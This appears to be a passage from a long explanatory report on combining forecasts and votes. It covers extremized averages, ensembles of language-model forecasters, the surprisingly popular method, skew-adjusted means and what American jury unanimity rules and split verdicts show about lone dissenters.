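All these averages treat disagreement as random error. The resulting loss of information was most visible shortly before the outcome, when some forecasters had probably seen news that others had missed. A prediction market, in which people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast, made the best use of scattered information in this comparison. One likely reason is that an informed dissenter can move the price by betting heavily, but is only one forecaster among many in an average.

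### When extremizing helps and when it hurts

The gains are smaller on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, than in the first-year Good Judgment data. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, a mean that gave more weight to recent forecasts had a Brier score of 0.122. Extremizing it with an exponent of 1.6, the best in hindsight, lowered the score to 0.112. The median scored 0.121, barely better than the mean.

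Changing the starting point improved the score further. The usual formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, but only 36% of these questions resolved "yes". Pushing the mean of the log odds away from 36%, with an exponent of about 1.7, scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for pushing it away from 50%. The 36% figure came from the outcomes of these same questions, so a forecaster at the time would have had to estimate it.

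The starting point matters most for rare events. Suppose an event normally has a 5% chance, and two forecasters with independent evidence each raise it to 20%. Their combined evidence justifies about 54%, but the usual extremizing formula with an exponent of 2.5 would lower their shared 20% to 3%. This happens even though the forecasters agree, because the formula pushes any probability below 50% toward zero, including one that is well above the event's normal rate.

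Extremizing loses its advantage in groups that already share information. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues mixed forecasters who worked alone with members of teams who could debate one another's predictions. They tested a method that estimates how much of the disagreement reflects different information and usually extremizes the average accordingly. It did well when most forecasters worked alone, but it did worse than averaging on the stretched scale when nearly all came from one team. In a team, most of the remaining disagreement is probably random error, and the method treated some of it as different information.

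Results are less consistent for superforecasters, the project's top 1% to 2% of participants each year. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar note that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, and Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found no method significantly better than plain averaging for superforecasters. But in the 2014 preprint of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the method that estimates overlap scored 0.123 on 123 events forecast by superforecasters, compared with 0.132 for the mean. That test used only forecasts from the first three days of each question, perhaps before the superforecasters had shared much of what they knew.

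An operator can learn the exponent from past results, but a learned exponent can also make forecasts worse. In tests by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, a learned correction sometimes added random error to long-range forecasts, especially for untrained teams, for which the researchers had the least data. The correction had probably fitted chance patterns in the past results.

### Pooled forecasts from language models

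Language models that learned from much the same text and read the same news should need an exponent close to 1, but a larger one can work well in practice. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's o3, now an old model, ten times on each of 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world forecasting questions. Each run searched the news separately and gave a probability.

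| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Trimmed mean of ten | 0.1142 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Mean of log odds, extremized | 0.1085 |
| Mean, extremized | 0.1076 |

Trimming the forecasts or taking their median made almost no difference, but extremizing improved on the mean by almost 6%. Alur and colleagues used an exponent of √3, about 1.73, which they took from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden instead of fitting it to the benchmark. The best exponent in hindsight was 2.27 for their system and 1.72 for human superforecasters on the same questions.

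Ten runs of one model probably don't have more separate information than a group of people. Alur and colleagues offer a different explanation, that models hedge. A model may give a forecast of 60% when its evidence justifies 85%, probably because of how companies train models on human feedback. Each forecast is then too close to 50% even before any averaging.

The exponent therefore combines two corrections that multiply on the log-odds scale, one for hedging and one for separate information. If the ten runs shared 90% of their information, the correction for separate information would be only 1.1, and the correction for hedging would have to be about 2.1 to reach 2.27. The 90% is only an illustration, because the runs searched separately and may have found different things. One way to separate the two corrections would be to fit an exponent to single forecasts and see how much larger it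 becomes for the average.

Using models from several companies may add little independent information. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. It estimates that three such models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, and the formula for the effective number of votes gives 1.2. These numbers are only a rough guide to the exponent that pooling justifies, because shared hedging also makes errors correlated. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) likewise found that the strongest general-purpose models made very similar predictions. With five forecasts per question, the best allocation divided them among GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting. The predictions of the fine-tuned model and Grok 4 differed most from the rest.

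Giving the models different evidence may do more than choosing different models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which agents with different evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more than agents with identical evidence. Such a panel would justify a larger exponent, at least until its members had shared their evidence. The survey recommends that studies of these panels report how much the evidence overlaps, and an operator needs the same information to choose an exponent.

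With enough past results, an operator can learn a weight for each model instead. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,121 pairings of language-model forecasters on ForecastBench. The equal-weight mean of log odds was at least as accurate as both members in 61% of pairings, and learned weights raised this to 91%. Some of the gain may come from extremizing, because the weights could add to more than 1, but learning also gave the better forecaster more influence.

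Learned weights on the probabilities themselves did even better, at 96%. That method can raise or lower all the forecasts together but can't push high ones up and low ones down at the same time, so underconfidence is probably not the only fault in the models' forecasts. Larger pools brought little benefit. In 11 of 16 comparison groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the group's strongest forecaster, and the number was still 11 with pools of five.

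If hedging is the main reason to extremize, a dissenting forecast deserves more attention. Suppose the nine forecasts of 20% and the one of 90% come from ten runs of one model. Correcting each for hedging with an exponent of 2.1 turns them into about 5% and 99%. Runs with the same training and similar evidence shouldn't be that far apart, so either the dissenting run has found something important or there is a mistake somewhere.

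Alur and colleagues tested two ways of using such disagreements. When they asked a model to read all ten forecasts with their reasoning and produce a better one, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, because it gave outliers too much weight. They then had a supervising model identify where the runs differed and search for evidence to resolve the differences, such as how often similar events happen. The system used the supervisor's new forecast only when the supervisor was highly confident in the change, and otherwise kept the mean. This scored 0.1125, slightly better than the mean's 0.1140. It isn't clear that the gain remains after extremizing, since the full system, with both the supervisor and extremizing, scored 0.1076, the same as extremizing the mean alone.

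## Finding an informed minority without a debate record

Ten forecasts alone don't show whether an outlier is mistaken or better informed. A classifier can look for clues in a debate, but many panels never debate. Researchers studying groups of people have found other sources of information, such as how members expect the rest of the group to answer and whether outliers in similar groups have usually been right.

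### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking everyone for an answer and a guess at how many others will give each answer. Their method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

In the earlier question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, suppose that 90% of people would say "yes" if it were the capital, and that 60% say "yes" even though it isn't. Anyone who knew these two rates could tell from a 60% "yes" vote that Philadelphia isn't the capital. The person counting the votes doesn't know the rates, but can roughly estimate them from the voters' predictions.

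Suppose the voters know that 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it were not, and they start from even odds. Someone who leans towards "yes" then thinks there is a 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and expects 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say "yes". Someone who leans towards "no" puts the chance at 20% and expects 66% to say "yes". Since 60% of voters lean towards "yes", the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. "No" gets 40% of the vote instead of the predicted 27%, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct.

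The "no" voters expect to lose by about two to one. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg usually also know that Philadelphia is bigger and more famous, so they can see why others would get it wrong. People who have never heard of Harrisburg have no reason to expect disagreement. In the actual survey, "yes" voters thought almost everyone would agree with them, while "no" voters expected to be in the minority.

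Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking for predictions. Prelec and colleagues show this with two invented examples that have identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers. One of the questions is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
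| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two cases. No rule based on votes and confidence alone could get both right.

The proof that the method works assumes an unlimited number of voters who reason perfectly about probabilities and know how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false. It also assumes that their private evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. Even under these assumptions, the method finds only the answer that the group's evidence best supports, so it fails if that evidence is misleading. The method can still work when voters reason less carefully. If each voter in the Philadelphia example assumes that their own answer is right, the predictions become 90% and 60%, which average 78%, and "no" still wins.

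### Tests with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 yes-or-no judgments about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

The art questions show how the method can help experts as well as amateurs. When an artwork was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Most works are cheap, and each professional allowed for this separately, so the vote counted the same background knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular method needed only about 25% of the votes to classify a work as expensive.

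The 21.3% figure probably overstates the benefit on ordinary questions. Each state-capital question named the state's largest city, so mistakes like the one about Philadelphia are common. For the general-knowledge test, the researchers chose questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. A typical set of questions has fewer wrong majorities to correct and more correct ones to overturn by mistake.

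The method also depends on people having some idea of what others think. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurélien Baillon points out that if everyone predicts a 50:50 split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority answer. Something close to this may have happened in the general-knowledge test, where the average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions.

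Results for future events are much weaker. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020), Rutchick, Ross and colleagues asked people to predict American football games, US elections and basketball games. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions and includes FiveThirtyEight, a website that used statistical models, for comparison.

| Forecasters | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
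|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| Football, best scorers on a quiz | 59.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3 | 71.8 | 86.4 |
| Elections, best scorers on a quiz | 79.6 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
| Basketball, mostly fans | 65.9 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

The method beat the majority when the forecasters had shown knowledge of the subject, but only by 2.5 football games, 3.5 elections and 6.5 basketball games, counting ties as half. It did worse than the majority among people who merely called themselves experts on politics. Rutchick and colleagues also describe an earlier football study by Lee and colleagues in which the method lost to a majority vote among self-described experts.

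The difference probably arises because some people already know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, while nobody knows who will win next Sunday's game. A minority that favours the underdog may have noticed something, but it can't know the result. The method has done well on other factual questions. Hosseini and colleagues extended it to rankings and asked 720 people to put places, films and artworks in order, four at a time. Combining their answers with their predictions of other people's answers recovered the true rankings better than a range of ordinary voting rules.

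### Applying the method to language models

*Beyond Majority Voting* adapts the method to language models without asking them to predict anything. It collects several models' answers to a large set of questions, with no answer key needed, and counts how often each pair of answers occurs together. If model B chose option 1 on 80% of the questions where model A did, then A's choice of option 1 counts as a prediction that B has an 80% chance of choosing it too. Averaging these predictions gives each option an expected number of votes, and the option whose actual votes most exceed that number wins.

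With two options, this turns out to be a weighted vote. Let r be a pair's agreement rate, rescaled so that 0 is what chance would produce and 1 means that they always agree. If R is a model's average r with the other models, and the program shuffles the options so that neither position is special, the model's vote has a weight of

1 − R

The method therefore gives less weight to models that usually agree with the others. That would make sense if they agreed because they shared mistakes. But if models err independently, as *Beyond Majority Voting* assumes in its main analysis, the ones that agree most are the most accurate, and the method gives them the least weight.

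One of its examples has two models that are always right and two that guess at random. A quarter of the time, both guessers choose the wrong answer and the vote is 2:2. The accurate models always agree with each other and agree with the guessers only by chance, so each has an R of 1/3 and a vote weight of 2/3. The guessers' votes each have a weight of 1, so the wrong answer wins 2 to 1.33. Overall, the method is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote that breaks ties at random.

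The adapted method also loses the most useful part of the original, which is a prediction about the specific question. Someone who knows about Harrisburg expects to be outnumbered on that question. The agreement rates are averages over all the questions, so they can't show that the other models are likely to get a particular one wrong. Under the 1 − R rule, a lone dissenter can never win a two-option vote. Rarely agreeing with the others raises its weight, but it also raises theirs, and their combined weight is always at least as large.

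*Beyond Majority Voting* offers a different explanation, which is that language models have fewer systematic biases than crowds of people, so there is less to correct. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that different models often chose the same wrong answer.

The alternative it proposes, inverse surprising popularity, uses what the models would have predicted if each had given a different answer. With two options, this changes the weight to 1 + R, so models that usually agree with the others count for more. In the example with two guessers, the right answer now always wins. Two further versions estimate each model's accuracy from the agreement rates and weight its vote accordingly. With two options, the weight is the log odds that the model is right.

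The researchers tested these methods on 16 panels of four models, each with one model from OpenAI and one from each of the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. All the models are now old. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the panel with the strongest model from each family. In UltraFeedback, the models judge which of two responses is better, and in ARMMAN, they predict whether a mother in an Indian health programme will listen to its next message.

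| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular | 72.3 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| Majority vote | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Inverse surprising popularity | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Weighted by estimated accuracy | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Best single model | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

The surprisingly popular method did worse than a majority vote with all 16 panels on MMLU and with 12 of the 16 on ARMMAN. It did better with 15 of the 16 on UltraFeedback, possibly because some of the weaker models favoured a particular position. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A 76% of the time on ARMMAN. If a panel tends to choose A, votes for B are more surprising, so the method may have corrected for this bias instead of finding an informed minority.

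The alternatives were much more consistent. Inverse surprising popularity beat the majority vote in 46 of the 48 combinations of panel and dataset, and the two accuracy-weighted methods beat it in 46 and 47. These methods still beat the majority vote when the panels contained two models from each of two families, which should make shared errors more common.

But these methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, which limits how well they can correct shared errors. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four strongest models chose the same wrong option, a majority vote was right 17.2% of the time and the accuracy-weighted methods were right 24.8% of the time. The correct answer could get at most two of the four votes on these questions, so some of the improvement probably came from breaking ties.

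An earlier paper, *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), applied a related idea to the text of a single model. "Surprisingly likely" responses were more accurate than standard baselines on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, where the popular answer is most suspect. Asking each model to predict the other models' answers would follow the human method more closely. A model that can identify a common misconception might well predict that others will repeat it.

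### The skew-adjusted extremized mean

When the answers are probabilities, the shape of their distribution can reveal a minority. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2024), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, add a term for this to the usual extremizing formula. If P is the final probability, their formula is

logit P = a + b × logit(mean) + c × (excess skewness)^(1/3)

"Logit" means the log odds. The constant a corrects for groups whose forecasts are generally too high or too low. The coefficient b controls extremizing, as the exponent did in the simpler formula. The new term depends on skewness, which measures how lopsided the forecasts are. Skewness is the average of the cubed differences from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is positive when a few forecasts are far above the rest and negative when a few are far below.

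Forecasts close to 0% or 100% are usually lopsided anyway, because the scale stops there. Powell and colleagues therefore subtract the skewness of a beta distribution, a standard curve for values between 0 and 1, with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ. That skewness is

2σ(1 − 2μ) / (μ(1 − μ) + σ²)

The remainder is the excess skewness. When a minority is small and far from the majority, skewness grows with the cube of the distance between them, so the cube root of the skewness is proportional to that distance.

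The new term moves the answer towards the minority if c is positive and away from it if c is negative. A program chooses a, b and c by fitting the formula to past questions whose outcomes are known. The fitted c is positive if outliers tended to be on the right side of those questions, and negative if they tended to be on the wrong side. Nobody has to know who the outliers were or what they argued to decide whether to give them more or less weight.

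Take the earlier example of nine forecasts of 20% and one of 90%. The mean is 0.27 and the standard deviation 0.21. The skewness is about 2.67, of which the beta distribution accounts for 0.80. That leaves an excess of 1.87, whose cube root is 1.23. The coefficients that Powell and colleagues fitted to geopolitical forecasts are a = −0.16, b = 4.88 and c = 3.08, which give

−0.16 + 4.88 × (−0.99) + 3.08 × 1.23 ≈ −1.22

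or a probability of about 23%. Plain extremizing, fitted to the same data, would give 2%. The dissenter has cancelled most of the effect of extremizing but has not persuaded the formula that the event is likely. With the coefficients for general-knowledge questions, the answer is 1.7%, compared with 0.1% for plain extremizing.

### The record of contrarian forecasters

Powell and colleagues tested the formula on 462 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, with about 500 forecasters each, and on 500 general-knowledge statements, with about 100 each. They repeatedly fitted the coefficients to 90% of the questions and scored the formula on the rest. The table shows the average Brier scores.

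| Method | Geopolitical events | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Extremized mean | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Mean of the five best past forecasters | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| Skew-adjusted extremized mean | 0.046 | 0.098 |

The fitted value of c was positive for both geopolitical events (3.08) and general knowledge (1.71), and both estimates were precise enough to rule out chance. Contrarians in these groups had been better informed than their weight in a plain average reflects. For geopolitical questions, adding the skewness term also raised b from 3.44 to 4.88. The formula can favour the majority's view more strongly because the new term reduces that effect when a minority disagrees.

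The skew adjustment added fewer right answers than the scores might suggest. On general knowledge, the skew-adjusted forecast was on the right side of 50% for 17 statements that plain extremizing got wrong, but on the wrong side for 11 that plain extremizing got right. On geopolitical questions, the share on the right side rose from 91% to 95%. Some of those questions appear more than once in the data, including one about whether Viktor Yanukovych would leave office as president of Ukraine, so the 462 results are not fully independent.

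Powell and colleagues suggest that contrarians do well because useful knowledge is "lumpy", meaning that a few people have a decisive piece of evidence that moves them far from everyone else. This fits the general-knowledge results, where the skewness term made the most difference on hard questions. But the researchers found only an association between skewness and outcomes. They had no data from groups with a misinformed minority, so they could not check whether the formula would learn to move away from one.

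It also needs a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, Powell and colleagues recommend at least 30 past events and 30 forecasts for each one. The example of ten forecasts shows why. Suppose the dissenter says 21% instead of 90%, while the other nine still say 20%. The excess skewness rises from 1.87 to 2.64, because skewness measures distance relative to the spread of the forecasts, which is now tiny. With the geopolitical coefficients, the formula gives 6.7%. If all ten had said 20%, there would be no skewness to measure and the other two terms would give 0.1%, so changing one forecast by one percentage point makes the estimated probability almost 70 times as high.

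This could easily happen with repeated runs of one language model, which may give nearly identical forecasts. An operator would at least need to ignore trivial differences, and could not simply reuse coefficients from human forecasters. Alur and colleagues' failed attempt to have a model reconsider its ten forecasts suggests that outliers among such runs may also deserve less trust than human contrarians. In such a panel, c might be close to zero or even negative.

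### When an outlier has earned more weight

The best evidence for favouring a minority comes from large groups of people answering questions on which a few members may have decisive knowledge. A small panel of models produces too few votes or forecasts for us to learn much from how they are split, so it matters more which model is dissenting and how accurate it has been.

If the models err independently on two-option questions, weighting votes by log odds shows when one model should overrule two. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Two models that are each right 75% of the time have odds of 3 to 1 each, which multiply to 9 to 1 when they agree, so the two sides are exactly balanced. If the weaker models are less accurate than that, the strong model should overrule them. If they are each 80% accurate, their combined odds are 16 to 1 and they should win, unless they tend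 to make the same mistakes. Two identical copies, for example, would count as one vote with odds of 4 to 1, and the 90% model should overrule them.

Real panels often include a model accurate enough to justify this kind of weight. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined groups of three models on three benchmarks. Cases where the strongest model was right and both others were wrong outnumbered the reverse by about 2.7 to 1 on MMLU-Pro, 3.3 to 1 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 to 1 on MuSiQue. Majority voting beat the strongest model in only a small minority of the groups.

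These ratios apply only to dissent from the strongest member. Identifying that member requires testing the models on questions from the same field with known answers. An overseer with those results should treat a lone objection from the strongest model as a serious reason to doubt the majority. Objections from weaker models are right less often but still have some value, since every group had at least one weaker member that was right on a question the strongest model got wrong.

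## Juries: what unanimity rules do for a lone objector

A jury can't give extra weight to its most accurate member, because nobody has tested the jurors on earlier cases. Each juror has one vote, and the court's rules determine what happens when one or two disagree with the rest. American states have used different rules for similar trials, so their records show what happens to dissent when a group can ignore it and when it can't.

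### Override, block or press

Some jury rules let the majority override an objector. In 1898 Louisiana began to allow convictions by nine of 12 jurors. According to The Marshall Project's *Their Sentences Are Unconstitutional but They're Still in Prison* (2022), the delegates who wrote the rule estimated how many Black people were likely to sit on a jury, then set the number of votes so that prosecutors could win convictions despite those jurors' objections. Louisiana later raised the number to ten, and Oregon also accepted 10–2 verdicts. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled in Ramos v. Louisiana that the Constitution requires a unanimous jury to convict someone of a serious crime. Ten jurors had voted to convict Evangelisto Ramos in 2016, and two had voted "not guilty". Snowden (2026) reports that the jury at his second trial unanimously acquitted him.

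Under a unanimity rule, one objector can block the verdict. The jury is then "hung", the judge declares a mistrial, and the prosecutor may start again with new jurors. This works much like escalation, since the objector sends the case to someone else without deciding it. *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) cites a 1975 study of California cases in which juries hung. About 26% of those cases ended in dismissal, 41% ended in a plea agreement, and a third went to a second trial.

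A lone juror can usually block an acquittal as well as a conviction. Povilonis (2026) points out in *Nonunanimous Acquittals* that 49 states require unanimity to acquit, so one juror convinced of the defendant's guilt can force a mistrial. Oregon is the exception and still accepts acquittals by ten votes to two.

A judge can also press the minority to yield. When jurors report that they can't agree, some judges give them an "Allen charge", named after an 1896 Supreme Court case. The judge tells jurors not to give up their views merely to agree, but asks those in the minority to reconsider because most of the others disagree with them. Abramson (2007) quotes the original reasoning in *Anger at Angry Jurors*, which was that dissenters should ask whether a doubt is reasonable if it made "no impression upon the minds of so many men, equally honest, equally intelligent".

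The charge has some justification, since by the margin rule ten independent jurors on the other side would be strong evidence that a dissenter is wrong. But jurors have all heard the same witnesses and then listened to one another, so the agreement of ten jurors is much weaker evidence than ten independent votes. The charge also gives the dissenter no new information about the case. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues cite psychological research that found that the charge works mainly through social pressure.

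It isn't clear that the charge breaks deadlocks. In the four courts that Hannaford-Agor and colleagues studied, judges gave such a charge to 20 struggling juries. Ten reached a verdict and ten hung on at least one count. Another 16 struggling juries received no help, and they also split evenly. The numbers are small, and judges may have saved the charge for the most stubborn disagreements.

### Jurors who would have decided differently

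A juror can join a unanimous verdict while disagreeing with it. Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, used questionnaires from nearly 3,500 jurors who had just sat in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The jurors were asked what verdict they would have given if the decision had been theirs alone.

On the paper's main measure, 38% of juries had at least one member who would have decided differently, and two other measures gave 46% and 54%. The abstract mistakenly describes this result as over one-third of jurors, but the results section shows that it is a share of juries. Only 351 of the 3,497 jurors, or 10%, disagreed with their own jury, and even that may be slightly low because the paper's totals seem to count jurors who skipped the question as agreeing. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, who collected the data, reported that 12.9% of jurors disagreed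 and another 7.7% were undecided.

Dissent was concentrated in certain trials. About nine jurors per trial returned the questionnaire. If each had independently had a 10% chance of disagreeing, more than 60% of juries would have had a dissenter, but only 38% did. One would expect this clustering if dissent is partly a sign of a difficult case.

Most dissenters did not use their power to block the verdict:

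| Juror's own verdict | Majority's view | Jurors | Gave in | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not guilty | Guilty | 167 | 108 (65%) | 59 (35%) |
| Guilty | Not guilty | 184 | 161 (87.5%) | 23 (12.5%) |

Jurors who favoured acquittal were almost three times as likely to hold out as jurors who favoured conviction. The standard of proof may explain much of this. A juror who thinks the defendant is guilty can accept that other jurors' doubts are reasonable, and the law then favours acquittal. But a juror with a doubt of their own is supposed to keep voting "not guilty" until someone resolves it.

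Not all of the 269 jurors who gave in did so under pressure. They had been less certain than the holdouts at the first vote and found the case harder to decide. Over 40% said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about a quarter of other jurors. They reported more domination by one or two people than jurors in the majority did, but still gave their juries fairly high ratings for open-mindedness and for the time they had to speak.

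Some dissenters may also have followed the law against their own wishes. On average, dissenters thought the legally correct outcome was less fair than other jurors did. A juror could want to let the defendant go and still believe that the evidence proved the charge. Waters and Hans also acknowledge that some jurors may have reported the view they held before the discussion. A trace of an earlier view doesn't prove that a juror still holds it, and the same is true of a language model that switches to its peers' answer.

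### Early majorities and hung juries

Since most dissenters give in, hung juries are uncommon. The classic American study, by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, found that 5.5% of criminal juries hung in the 1950s. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found a rate of 6.2% in 30 large counties between 1996 and 1998, and 2% to 3% a year in federal criminal trials between 1980 and 1997. Comparisons are rough because some courts count a jury as hung if it disagrees on any charge, and others only if it disagrees on all of them.

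The next table compares the first vote in the jury room with the outcome on the main charge. The figures come from the same four courts as the questionnaires.

| First vote | Acquitted | Hung | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly for acquittal | 67 | 1 | 3 |
| Slightly for acquittal | 29 | 7 | 9 |
| Evenly split | 21 | 7 | 23 |
| Slightly for conviction | 10 | 9 | 32 |
| Strongly for conviction | 11 | 1 | 77 |

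Strong majorities usually prevailed. Of the 89 juries that leaned strongly towards conviction, 11 acquitted (12%), and of the 71 that leaned strongly towards acquittal, three convicted (4%). The difference between the two rates could be due to chance. Abramson notes that the researchers don't define a strong majority, so these cases don't all match the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror persuades the other 11.

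Small minorities seldom blocked a verdict. Only two of the 160 juries with a strong early majority hung, compared with 23 of the other 147 (16%). Kalven and Zeisel had noticed the same pattern and concluded that a juror who holds out to the end probably had allies at the beginning. A juror who starts alone usually joins the others and occasionally wins them over.

Those occasional reversals might never happen if the majority could override the minority. If a strong majority meant at least ten of 12, all 11 juries that changed from conviction to acquittal could have convicted at their first vote under Louisiana's rule. Experiments with mock juries, which Hannaford-Agor and colleagues review, suggest many would have. Juries that didn't need unanimity deliberated for less time and often stopped once they had enough votes. Under a unanimity rule, jurors in the minority had more chance to make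 their case and were more satisfied with their part in the discussion.

The timing of the vote may also matter. Hung juries reported voting earlier in their deliberations than juries that reached a verdict, and mock juries that began with a public vote deadlocked more often than those that first worked through the evidence. These findings may not count against recording models' answers before a debate. Juries that are already divided may vote sooner, and a public vote commits jurors in front of the others, whereas a program can save each model's first answer without showing it to the rest.

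### The case that unanimity convicts the innocent

In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that if jurors think about when their votes matter, requiring unanimity can make them more likely to convict an innocent defendant, even though 12 people are harder to persuade than ten.

Suppose one "not guilty" vote is enough to acquit. A juror's vote then changes the result only if all the others vote "guilty". If the others are voting on what they saw in the evidence, a juror who leans towards innocence can reason that everyone else must have seen signs of guilt. That outweighs one contrary impression, so the juror should vote "guilty". But if every juror reasons this way, a unanimous verdict no longer means they all found the evidence convincing.

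A six-person jury shows how large the effect could be. Each juror receives a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. The jurors can't talk to each other, and they want to convict if guilt is more likely than not. If everyone votes according to their clue, an innocent person is convicted only when all six clues are wrong, which happens 0.07% of the time. But this way of voting isn't stable, because a juror whose clue points to innocence would do better to vote to convict.

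In a stable pattern, jurors with a clue of innocence still vote "guilty" with some probability s. An innocent defendant then faces a "guilty" vote from each juror with probability 0.3 + 0.7s, and a guilty defendant with probability 0.7 + 0.3s. A juror with a clue of innocence must be indifferent between the two votes when the other five have voted "guilty", which requires

(3/7) × ((0.7 + 0.3s)/(0.3 + 0.7s))⁵ = 1

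The solution is s = 0.65, so under unanimity the jury convicts 19% of innocent defendants and acquits 49% of guilty ones. If four votes were enough to convict, jurors could vote honestly, and both error rates would be lower, at 7% and 26%.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory with groups of three and six people in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Under unanimity, many participants voted "guilty" against their own clue, as the theory predicts. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. One possible reason is that the predicted error rate is very sensitive to how people vote. In the example above, if s were 0.5 instead of 0.65, wrongful convictions would fall from 19% to under 8%.

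The model also leaves out discussion and mistrials. Jurors who want the same thing can share their clues before voting, so they all have the same evidence and don't need to guess what the others saw. In the experiment, participants who could take a straw vote mostly reported their clues honestly. Real jurors do talk, but they don't always want the same thing. A holdout usually causes a retrial instead of an acquittal.

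The argument still gives a reason to doubt that votes reflect members' opinions. If one objection can block a decision, members may withhold theirs for reasons unrelated to what they believe. A panel of models could avoid this by reporting each member's opinion separately from its vote.

### Whether outvoted jurors were right

None of this shows how often dissenting jurors are right, because there is no independent record of the correct verdict. The closest substitute is the opinion of the judge, who hears the same evidence. In Kalven and Zeisel's study, juries hung in 10% of the trials in which the judge thought the evidence was close. When the judge thought the evidence clearly favoured one side, juries hung in 2% of simple cases and 5% of complex ones.

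More recent evidence points the same way. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues studied questionnaires from 46 hung juries and could identify a main cause in 43. In 27 of these, the main cause was weak evidence. The researchers relied on their own judgment to identify causes, and they already knew that the juries had hung. But the judges had rated the chance of a hung jury before they knew the outcome, and their ratings averaged 38% for juries that hung and 19% for those that reached a verdict.

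Disagreement among jurors is a sign of a doubtful case, but it doesn't mean the objector is right. In one drug trial, the jury hung 11–1 in favour of conviction because of doubts about the police testimony. The judge understood those doubts but would have convicted. Two jurors said they would have acquitted if deciding alone, so one of them seems to have given in to the majority.

Exonerations offer a more direct test, since they identify defendants who should not have been convicted. In a 2020 brief to the Supreme Court, Innocence Project New Orleans, a law office that represents prisoners with claims of innocence, counted 62 exonerations in Louisiana. In 33 of these cases the law had allowed a split verdict, and at least 15 of the 33 juries had split (45%). Two years later, the office's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* raised the count to at least 20 split juries in 39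 such cases (51%).

These percentages mean little unless we know how often juries split in general. The Advocate, a Louisiana newspaper, examined convictions by 12-member juries from 2011 to 2016 and found that about 40% had one or two holdouts (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Split verdicts were therefore only slightly more common among the exonerated than among everyone convicted.

The Innocence Project cites a range of estimates for the share of convictions that are wrongful, and 5% falls within it. At that rate, if 40% of all convictions and 51% of wrongful ones come from split juries, about 6.4% of split convictions would be wrongful, compared with 4.1% of unanimous ones. A split conviction would therefore be about 1.6 times as likely to be wrongful as a unanimous one. For three independent models that are each right 90% of the time, a majority answer is 73 times as likely to be wrong when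 the vote is split as when it is unanimous.

Even 1.6 is uncertain. With only 39 cases, the true share of splits could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%, so there may be no difference. Three of the cases also came from a single jury, which convicted the cousins Glenn Davis, Larry Delmore and Terrence Meyers together by ten votes to two. Counting that jury once changes the 2020 figure from 15 of 33 to 13 of 31, or 42%, which is almost the same as the general rate.

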